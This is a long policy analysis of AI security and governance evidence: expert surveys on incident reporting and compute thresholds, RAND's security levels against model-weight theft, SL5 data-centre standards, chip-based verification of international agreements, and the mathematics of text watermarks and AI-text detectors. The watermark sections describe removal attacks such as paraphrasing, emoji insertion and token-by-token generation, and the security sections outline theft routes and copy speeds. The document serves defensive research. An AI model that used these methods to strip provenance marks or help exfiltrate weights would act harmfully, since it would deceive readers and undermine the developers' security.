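The surveys contain almost nothing on provenance. O'Brien and colleagues included an area on detecting and attributing the outputs of language models, with watermarks and fingerprints as examples. But they excluded any area that had two or fewer ratings for either question, and this was one of the 29 excluded. So were the other three areas in its category, accountability, including methods for auditing AI systems. In February 2025 the team had invited 45 more experts in the categories with few replies, but these areas still got too few ratings. Most of the sample were machine-learning academics, so the missing scores may reflect who took part more than the value of watermarks. Uuk's list of 27 measures had no item for watermarks, signed metadata or model fingerprints.

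On harm attribution, respondents strongly favoured collecting and sharing information. Uuk's item on incident reports and security information had the highest agreement of any item for three of the four risks, and at least 70 per cent agreement for the fourth. Many experts compared it with aviation, where airlines and pilots also report near misses. Some stressed that companies would need clear procedures and incentives to report, and one warned that regulators might receive more information than they could handle.

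The survey largely assumed away the problem raised in that last warning. Ziosi and colleagues noted that few reported incidents now draw a visible response, but a competent regulator would presumably respond to more of them. The 91 per cent agreement is best read as support for a reporting system that works, and it does not show whether existing systems reduce harm. The survey item also combined two activities. A company that tells its rivals about a new hacking technique may prevent the next theft even if no one establishes who caused the last one.

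O'Brien's respondents agreed unusually closely about monitoring AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Nine people rated this area, more than rated any of the security areas, and they gave it high scores for importance and tractability. Better records of what an agent did would help investigators reconstruct an attack like the one on Hugging Face, if the agent's operator kept the records and handed them over. Some respondents worried that monitoring overlaps with surveillance and wanted funders to support monitoring outside direct government control.

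### Compute thresholds

The fullest picture of specialist opinion on compute comes from Schuett and colleagues, who surveyed the OECD's network of AI experts and outside researchers in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Their answers varied most on whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute, but only slightly more than on the next statement (standard deviations of 0.97 and 0.96).

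Opinions differed partly by employer. Respondents from the private sector were close to neutral on using compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny, with an average of −0.17, while everyone else averaged +0.79. The averages don't show whether this gap reflects self-interest or expertise. Companies that train large models would bear the burden of that scrutiny, but they may also know more about how far training efficiency has improved, which would make a fixed number of operations a worse guide to what a model can do.

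In written answers to a public consultation with 45 participants, 19 said that compute is a useful stand-in for capability and can be checked before a model is built or released. Twelve valued that it can be counted. But 25 called it an imperfect guide to risk, and 14 expected compute thresholds to become outdated. A developer might use better data or a more efficient method to reach the same capability while staying under the limit. One participant pointed out that a low threshold would catch too many models and a high one would miss some that already cause harm.

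These positions overlap a good deal, since someone can accept that compute predicts risk poorly and still want it as an easy first filter for deciding which models to examine. Twenty-six consultation participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold, three thought them sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them. Respondents to the expert survey widely agreed that training compute should not by itself determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks. European and Californian law are largely consistent with this view, since they use compute to select developers for extra duties.

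Respondents were less sure about the details. They leaned against a single compute threshold, with an average score of −0.53, but did not clearly prefer an alternative. On the proposal for at least two tiers, 24 per cent were neutral and 14 per cent answered "I don't know", the highest such share for any statement. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because none asked directly whether thresholds are an appropriate tool.

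Despite the moderate support for compute-based scrutiny, Uuk and colleagues' respondents rated registering training runs at or near the bottom of the list for all four risks, even though most of them came from universities and non-profits and they could assume that a competent regulator would run the register. The questions again explain much of the difference. Schuett and colleagues asked whether compute should help decide which systems deserve a closer look. Uuk and colleagues asked whether registration would effectively reduce a risk, and registering a dangerous model does not make it safer until somebody examines it. The same respondents rated examination itself much higher, with between 70 and 86 per cent agreeing that risk assessments before release would help.

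Of all 98 statements in Schuett's survey, respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average of +1.56. Three consultation participants named outside verification as an advantage of compute thresholds. To check a developer's declaration, an outsider would need access to the developer's records or a reliable way to measure what the chips had done. None of the three surveys asked specialists whether such measurement is possible.

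## How ready security standards and verification plans are

A specialist can be confident that a measure would help without knowing whether anyone could build it in time. Engineers and security researchers have studied whether measures can be built in time most closely for model theft and compute monitoring. They list the parts a measure needs, separate those already on the market from those that need research, and sometimes estimate how long the research would take. Most of their evidence comes from interviews and workshops, so it shares some of the weaknesses of surveys, but a claim that a chip lacks a particular feature is much easier to check than a rating out of five.

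### How RAND built its scale

The five security levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They first sorted attackers by resources and capabilities into five classes, one for each level.

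The researchers then listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery, picking up a computer's radio emissions or sending in soldiers. The list also includes model extraction and distillation. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems, though not necessarily against AI companies.

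Experts scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. Any score above 1 meant that the corresponding security level should include a defence against that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for one or both of the two strongest, which consist largely of state agencies. A company that prepares only for criminals and dishonest employees may therefore have no defence against eight methods that a foreign intelligence service could use.

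RAND based the levels on expert opinion and did not test the defences by attacking real systems. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but agreed much less about the highest. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. More interviews would probably not settle this, because the evidence is secret. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

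### What the five levels require

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | State of the measures in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates, commercial security products | Widely available |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Established good practice |
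| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few central copies of the weights, narrow software interfaces to them, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence | Mostly existing methods; experts disputed details |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers | Confidential computing not ready for production |
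| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers | Not achievable |

SL2 offers no protection against insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Security assessments reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. A company below SL3 may therefore be exposed to its own staff as well as to foreign states.

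Moving from SL3 to SL4 is harder than it looks because, from SL4 upwards, engineers can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for the most important protections. They have to build them into specialised hardware, which may change how companies design their data centres. One such protection is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes and a written answer only a few kilobytes, so a slow enough connection can let answers out while making it impractically slow to copy the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this idea. Some called it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

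They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or infeasible. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers run experiments through an interface that doesn't allow them to copy the weights.

RAND presents the levels as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or compliance rules. Two competent assessors could therefore rate the same company differently, so a reported rating means little without an account of what the assessor checked.

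### Standards for AI data centres in 2026

Companies still have no finished security standard written for AI data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, draws on input from 21 experts and recommends that governments develop a standard in phases, starting with current best practice. IAPS says the market has not filled the gap because a company does not bear all the harm from a theft that damages national security or its competitors, so it has reason to spend too little on preventing one.

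Companies already use general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most common ones with how companies train frontier models. Ordinary standards assume that defenders can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips, at speeds that may make inspection infeasible. Operators also save the partly trained model periodically so they can resume after a failure, and each of these checkpoints is a portable copy that someone could steal. An operator may hesitate to stop a training run after an alarm because idle chips are expensive.

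The Foundation recommends starting with NIST's SP 800-53, an existing catalogue of security controls, and writing a supplement for AI. NIST has begun to prepare its own guidelines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, describes the main threats and makes basic recommendations, such as logging queries and answers to help detect distillation, and requiring human approval before a new model goes into service. The draft covers only computers, storage, networks and their management. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to other projects, though several of RAND's 38 routes involve them. NIST collected comments until 25 September 2026 and intends the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so a company cannot yet use it to prove that it is secure.

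RAND has also been working on a standard for SL3. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop in July lists a talk on it by RAND's Jair Aguirre, as well as a talk on SL5. A common test for SL3 would be useful sooner than one for SL5, because it could settle whether leading companies have reached the level that assessors give them.

### The plan for SL5

The most detailed public work on SL5 comes from a task force of security engineers, AI companies, data-centre operators and former officials. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse every part of the draft.

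The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A June update contains 43 controls in ten families, but a company would also need many others from existing high-security standards.

The design is a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, a "weight enclave" holds the machines that work directly with the weights, and those machines run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Transfers too large for that limit must travel on encrypted disks. The rooms follow American rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding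 against radio emissions and at least two authorised people present at all times.

These rules conflict with the way some companies now train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre to train a single model across them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under their transfer limit. They mention exchanging results on disks once a day as one speculative solution.

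Current chips are another obstacle. Confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies partly on a protected area in the server's main processor, whereas the SL5 draft requires the AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and laboratory attacks have since exploited this gap. In NIST's draft, Guo and Tomlinson are more positive about confidential computing and recommend it as protection even from the data centre's own operator. Much of this difference arises because NIST's draft offers general advice to operators, while the task force expects spies with physical access and years to prepare.

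Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government help, or how far the privacy laws of California and Illinois would let it monitor them. They have no reliable way to detect training data or prompts designed to sabotage a model. They also don't yet know whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the most capable states, how tightly to limit outgoing data, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The target of 2028 or 2029 is best read as a goal that depends on chip makers and governments as well as AI companies. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to do much of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, predicts on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without such a push AI companies will probably automate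 AI research before they reach SL5.

### Why RAND now says that SL5 is possible

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders could construct SL5 facilities today with proven technologies. The two conclusions concern different facilities. The 2024 study considered companies that train models, do research on them and serve the public over the internet. The facilities proposed in 2026 would only run finished models, with fixed software, very limited connections and one-way data links. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

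*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March, describes a similar approach, with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit. An AI company could hardly work with fixed software, since its researchers change it all the time. A defence ministry that wants to run one model for years might accept the restrictions.

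This explains most of the apparent conflict, but the claim of readiness still needs testing. A system built from proven parts may still be insecure, and RAND itself recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. A sealed facility also protects a model only after it arrives. If the company that trained the model was at SL3, a foreign intelligence service could have stolen the weights before delivery.

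### Ideas are harder to contain than weights

Developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, and a thief who obtains these methods can build a comparable model more cheaply without stealing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years' worth of improvements would need about an eighth of the compute.

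This RAND study applies the 2024 method to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better models. It identifies 44 routes of attack and again defines five levels. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist in code, messages, documents and the memories of many employees. Someone can pass it on in a short conversation or photograph it on a screen. Limiting outgoing data works for weights because they are so large, but it does almost nothing to protect insights.

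Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing knowledge into compartments so that few people know all of it. The first two levels involve ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal classification and monitoring for insider threats, which defence contractors already manage. At the upper levels a company would restrict its researchers' travel and remote work and might have to house some of them on site, so it might lose the researchers whose ideas it wanted to protect.

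The experts agreed that insiders and human spies are among the main risks to insights, but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding. Experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether these measures were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence services mostly considered them essential against states. Both groups were discussing the same attackers, so different assumptions about the threat don't explain the disagreement, although secret experience may explain part of it. The experts mostly accepted each other's facts about lost productivity, but differed over whether the protection justified the loss.

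Stronger security for weights can still make sense without equal security for insights, and the study allows a company to choose different levels for each. But securing the weights delays a rival less if it has plenty of chips, since it could use stolen insights to train its own model.

### Six ways to verify how others use compute

Security standards help a company protect its own models, while verification plans help governments check what others do with their chips. Governments might need such checks, for instance, under a treaty that requires safety tests before a powerful model goes into wide use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how verification could work against a state determined to cheat. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

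An inspector has to establish that the declared work follows the rules and that no large undeclared work is taking place. The second task requires accounting for the data centre's chip-hours. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the inspector can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, 200,000 remain unexplained. That is too few to hide a training run of a million chip-hours in one month, but the same gap every month would be enough over five months.

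Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance on its own, and together they would compensate for one another's failures.

**Security features inside chips** could keep a trustworthy record of the chips' work. Some basic features, such as checking that a chip starts up with authorised software, are already common because they also protect against hackers. Researchers still need a way to tell from the record what a program does when its owner has tried to disguise it. They also need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, since a hostile manufacturer could have altered it. These features could eventually give the most exact results, but owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

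**Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would require new hardware around the chips. Researchers still lack a method for proving from this traffic that the chips ran the declared program and nothing else. Both sides would also need a small computing cluster that they trust to analyse the data without leaking secrets.

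**Sensors** such as power meters would estimate how much computing a data centre did in total. Inspectors would then rerun small samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster to check that the declarations were accurate and added up to that total. Researchers have to learn how to recognise code or data designed to pass this check, and how much power a given workload should use. The costs would include making and installing the sensors, and building tamper-proof server enclosures and the trusted cluster.

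The other three layers depend on people. **Whistleblower programmes** and **interviews with staff** have precedents and need little new technology. **National intelligence services** can collect evidence without the other state's permission, although third parties may struggle to check their reports. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how well any of the three would work. A state might staff a secret project only with loyal people, some of whom might lie convincingly.

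They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but those answers are far from tested. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, so a government that needed verification next year would have to rely mainly on people.

### What inspectors on site could replace

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although the vast majority of the methods studied need years of research first. They consider early verification feasible because they assume strong political will. A state that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres can do without much of the technology.

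Chip location is the clearest example. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from each server. This method requires a secret key on the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors could instead count the chips, install cameras and check that none leave. They could start immediately, but only at sites the state has declared or others have found. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because there are few factories to watch.

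Inspectors could also enforce a physical limit on how fast chips exchange data. They might allow 128 chips to exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with any others. Such a group could still answer text queries, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this requires only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. The SL5 draft, which Thiergart also co-wrote, includes a similar limit on outgoing data, but its purpose is to prevent theft rather than training.

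Cameras and cable checks cannot show what a program does, so Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running samples of the work and fitting secure processors beside the chips. Such a processor could compare a chip's memory with the declared work, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. This is an expert estimate for a design nobody had built, and it excludes the time to install the devices in every relevant data centre. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power measurements alone could identify training that a data centre's operator wants to hide.

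The two papers agree on most of the technology, and both assume that any cheater would be a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues emphasize methods that protect secrets, which states may need before they allow inspections. Scher and Thiergart more often consider what would be possible if states agreed to intrusive inspections. This difference is political, and better chips would resolve only part of it.

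They disagree more directly about whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Neither view is based on a trial in an AI project. A programme might work well in a company where employees can resign and speak to journalists, but badly in a state that threatens employees' families.

The minimum size of data centre that inspectors would need to monitor is also unsettled. Developers are getting better at dividing a training run among many sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch fairly small ones. A site with 5,000 chips might be harmless alone but part of a violation when linked to others. Each additional site would need its own sensors, cameras or inspectors.

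### The dispute over checks built into chips

Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for functions in or beside a chip that help enforce rules about its use. A mechanism might report the chip's location, keep a record of its work, limit its connections to other chips or stop it from working without a valid licence. People who argue about these mechanisms often have different functions in mind. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require only location verification.

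Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips did not contain back doors or "kill switches" and never should. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He distinguished these from features that customers choose and control themselves, such as software for finding a lost phone.

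This is a good argument against remote shutdown, since an attacker who took over the mechanism could switch off hospitals' and banks' computers along with everyone else's. The argument is weaker against location reporting, because a stolen key would let a smuggler deceive the government but would not by itself disable anything. Baker and colleagues accept that enforcement mechanisms need special care, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action and using open designs that outsiders can examine. Engineers have not yet produced designs of that quality, and chip makers would then have to adopt them.

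A detailed record of a chip's work could expose model weights, code or customers' data, and a government might use it to watch political opponents or gain control over an industry. Defenders of the mechanisms reply that a location check can reveal only a general area, that secure hardware can analyse records without showing them to anyone, and that the rules need to apply only to very large users. The replies about location and large users are convincing for a narrowly drafted law, though a later government could widen it. The reply about secure hardware depends on confidential computing, which is not yet secure enough against attacks by states.

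The trade objection is that foreign customers will avoid chips that might send information to the US government. Nvidia had reason to worry about this, because days before Reber's article, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks could help exporters. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries, which also blocks harmless uses, and it might permit more sales if it could rely on the checks. Exporters would benefit only if the government relaxed its restrictions and buyers accepted the checks. Otherwise, Nvidia would bear the cost of the mechanism and might lose customers to manufacturers that do not include one.

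Independent researchers cannot easily judge the security claims behind either the standards or the verification plans. IAPS notes that AI chips are probably poorly defended against attackers who measure their power use or emissions, and that secret designs make the problem hard to study. Both SL5 and on-chip verification call for chips that resist tampering and can prove which software they are running. An AI company that wants to protect its weights therefore has reason to pay for some of the hardware that inspectors would need, but much less reason to pay for the part that reports on its own work.

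### Maturity, responsibility and obstacles

| Measure | Maturity in 2026 | Who must act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 security | In general use | AI companies | Applying it everywhere, without gaps |
| SL3 security | Existing methods; RAND standard in preparation | AI companies | Insiders; limits on who can use the weights |
| SL4 security | Some parts exist | AI companies, chip makers | Hardware protection; lost productivity |
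| SL5 for training and research | First draft of a standard; target of 2028 or 2029 | AI companies, chip makers, governments | Suitable chips, staff vetting, links between sites |
| SL5 for running finished models | Proven parts; needs detailed design and prototypes | Data-centre builders, government customers | Fixed software and very limited connections |
| Basic protection of insights | Good practice already known | AI companies | Knowledge spread among many people |
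| Protection of insights from top state attackers | Described but years from full use | AI companies, governments | Severe restrictions on researchers |
| Counting chips on site | Could start immediately | Governments, data-centre owners | Permission to enter; undeclared sites |
| Location reports from chips | Needs more secure chips | Chip makers, export authorities | Theft of the secret key |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Data-centre owners, inspectors | Continuous physical monitoring |
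| Work records inside chips | Basic features exist; verification needs research | Chip makers, governments | Disguised programs and untrusted manufacturers |
| Network taps | Research; one related device possible in under two years, plus installation | Hardware makers, data-centre owners | Proving that no other work took place |
| Power sensors and re-running samples | Research | Data-centre owners, governments | Faked workloads; a cluster that both sides trust |
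| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready to start | Governments, AI companies | Unknown effectiveness against loyal or frightened staff |
| National intelligence | In use for other purposes | Governments | Evidence that others cannot easily check |

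## What mathematics and simple calculation establish

A proof or calculation holds wherever its assumptions hold, so it can settle questions that surveys and workshops leave open. Much of the argument is then about the assumptions, which are often easier to check than a general claim that a measure works.

### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the simple watermark that makes a model favour part of its vocabulary. Before the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), software feeds the previous token into a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. That number determines which tokens go on a "green list" and which go on a "red list", and the software slightly raises the model's score for every green token.

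The bonus has more effect when the model has more suitable words to choose from. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and the bonus is 2, one of the settings the researchers tested. When many words are equally likely, the chance of a green one rises from 50 to 88 per cent. When a red word has a 99 per cent chance of being picked, the bonus lowers that chance only to about 96 per cent. The watermark therefore builds up mainly in passages that could be worded in many ways, and it changes little of the other text.

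A detector with the hash function and any secret key can count the green tokens without access to the model. It then calculates a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what would be expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation.

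If half the vocabulary is green, an author who doesn't know the green lists would use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. This exceeds the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest, so the detector flags the text. Unmarked text should exceed that threshold about three times in 100,000.

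Suppose someone rewrites the text and the count of green tokens falls to 112. The score drops to about 1.7. Unmarked text scores that high about one time in 22, so the detector has to let the text pass. Replacing 60 well-spaced tokens out of 200 can be enough to cause this drop. Each new token changes the colour at its own position and the lists for the next token, so the replacements disturb 120 positions. If half of those are green by chance, the expected count is 112.

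The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. If the proportion of green tokens in the rewritten text stays at 56 per cent, the score grows with the square root of the text's length and passes 4 at about 1,100 tokens. A student who replaces three words in ten could therefore hide the watermark in a paragraph but not in an essay. A claim that a text watermark "survives paraphrasing" means little unless the text's length and the amount of paraphrasing are given.

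The formula assumes that the model had some choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens with a small model and detected 98.4 per cent of them. Most of the misses were predictable passages, typically ones in which the model had repeated memorised human text. Computer code is also hard to watermark because the start of a standard line often determines the rest. Predictability also hampers outsiders trying to find out whether a company uses a watermark, because, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) explains, a watermark cannot shift the model's choice when one word is nearly certain.

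The formula also treats each token as independent evidence, which is wrong when a text repeats itself. If a human author uses the same green pair of words 60 times in a 200-token list, and half of the other 140 tokens are green, the count is 130 and the detector wrongly flags the text as watermarked. Counting each pair only once largely solves this. A smaller concern is that the figure of three in 100,000 assumes the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Simulations in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) show almost no deviation from it when the vocabulary is large compared with the text, as it is for a 200-token passage and a vocabulary of 50,000.

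### Hiding a watermark and removing one

The green list changes how often a model uses certain words, so a patient user might notice it, and the text might get slightly worse. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a developer can avoid both problems. Models normally use random numbers to choose among likely tokens. In this scheme, the model starts its answer normally. Once that opening contains enough randomness, the software combines it with a secret key to calculate the "random" numbers for the rest. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the text follows them. Anyone else would need an infeasible amount of computing to tell the marked model from the original, even after asking it many questions.

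The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, the scheme almost never flags text that someone wrote without the key.

An undetectable watermark needs a fairly unpredictable answer. Christ and colleagues measure unpredictability by the probability that the model would give exactly that answer. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 contains about ten bits of randomness. A user could detect any watermark on such an answer by asking the same question many thousands of times and comparing how often each answer came up with its frequency in the unmarked model. The number of questions needed grows exponentially with the randomness, so this test works on a one-line fact but not on a page of free prose.

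A few months later, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. Under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even if the developer keeps the detector and its key secret.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge the quality of an answer, for instance by having another model grade it. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and, over many steps, can lead to a wide range of other good answers. The attacker replaces a short stretch of the text with words from a small unmarked model and keeps the new version only if it is at least as good as the original. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers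 to the prompt. Only a tiny share of those can count as watermarked, because otherwise the detector would often flag human writing. The final text is therefore almost certainly unmarked, even though the attacker never learns how the watermark worked or whether there was one.

The two theorems are compatible because one concerns noticing a watermark and the other concerns erasing it. Christ and colleagues promise detection only if the text still contains an unbroken stretch with enough randomness, and Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves no such stretch. Christ and colleagues also prove that undetectable watermarks can't be made completely unremovable. A user who can dictate how an answer begins can request one token, add it to the end of that opening, request the next token and so on. Each token is then the first one generated for a new answer, and first tokens have to look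 unmarked for the watermark to stay unnoticeable, so the finished text carries no detectable watermark.

At GPT-4's 2023 prices, that attack would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token answer from 48 cents to about $960. A much cheaper attack is to ask the model to put an emoji after each word, then delete the emojis from its answer. This defeats any watermark that depends on consecutive tokens, including the green list and the undetectable scheme, though the unusual request may affect the quality of the answer.

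The assumptions behind the impossibility theorem are plausible for essays, emails and product reviews. They are less plausible where the attacker cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, as when a layman wants to pass off a medical text as expert work. The second assumption is also demanding. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) formally restates it as a requirement that small changes can lead from any acceptable answer to any other without passing through an unacceptable one, for every prompt and every quality level above a minimum. Changing one definition in a contract may make ten other clauses wrong until someone changes them too, so an attacker who rejects every flawed draft could get stuck.

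The attacker must also accept some change of meaning, because the theorem guarantees only that quality is preserved. This may not matter to a student who needs an essay that would get the same grade, but it limits someone who needs a specific false statement in specific words. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and their trial attack defeated three text watermarks with little loss of quality. Neither shows how much effort a typical cheat would make.

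Mathematicians have also proved that watermarks can survive limited editing. Golowich and Moitra (2024) constructed undetectable watermarks that withstand an attacker who inserts, deletes or replaces up to a fixed fraction of the text. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which assumes the attacker can change as much as necessary.

Robust schemes of this kind often use pseudorandom codes. These error-correcting codes let a reader recover a message despite some errors, and the coded message looks random to anyone without the key. Their secrecy rests on narrower assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), researchers have built such codes on the assumption that it is very hard to solve a large set of equations when some of the answers are wrong. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from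 Permuted Puzzles* (2025) relies on a newer conjecture and tests it, because few other researchers had yet tried to break it.

The same paper describes an image watermark whose developers traded secrecy for robustness. The proof of secrecy holds for large enough settings, but the developers chose the most robust version of the code, whose hidden pattern links positions in groups of three. An attacker can recover the key by trying every group. A code with 10,000 positions has at most a trillion combinations, which ordinary computers can search.

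### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Detectors that do not rely on a watermark use differences in style between human and machine text. Suppose that such a detector flags 95 per cent of AI-written documents and 1 per cent of human-written ones. A publisher runs it on a million documents, of which 1 per cent are AI-written. The detector flags 9,500 of the 10,000 AI-written documents and 9,900 of the 990,000 human-written ones, so only 49 per cent of the documents it flags are AI-written.

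| AI-written share | Human texts wrongly flagged | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.003% | 9,500 | 30 | 99.7% |

All four rows assume that the detector catches 95 per cent of AI documents. When AI documents are rare, accusations become unreliable once the rate of false flags is about as high as the share of AI documents. Reducing false flags helps much more than catching every AI document, which in the second row would raise the proportion of correct flags only from 49 to just over 50 per cent.

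The last row uses the false-flag rate of the green-list watermark. A developer can calculate this rate in advance because the colours are random, which is the main advantage of planting a signal over guessing from style. Style-based detectors allow no such calculation, so users have to rely on tests with sample texts, which may not resemble the documents they want to check. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which several detectors flagged non-native English writers more often than others. For such a group, the false-flag rate could be well above 1 per cent even if that figure was accurate on average.

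But the last row is favourable to watermarks, since it assumes that 95 per cent of the AI documents carry one. If only a third came from models with a watermark, the detector would find about 3,200 of the 10,000. Almost all the documents it flagged would still be AI-written, but it would miss most of the AI documents. That might be acceptable to a university that wants to avoid punishing innocent students, but probably not to an election authority looking for large numbers of fake letters.

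Running a second detector on the flagged documents would leave 9,025 correct flags and only 99 false ones if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In practice, two detectors that both react to plain, regular prose will often wrongly flag the same people. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, such as customers who are distilling a model among millions who aren't. A company that closes accounts automatically needs to know its false-flag rate first.

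### How fast a model can leave

A one-terabyte model is eight trillion bits, so copying it over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A thief who gets in on a Saturday night could finish copying it before anyone reads the alarm.

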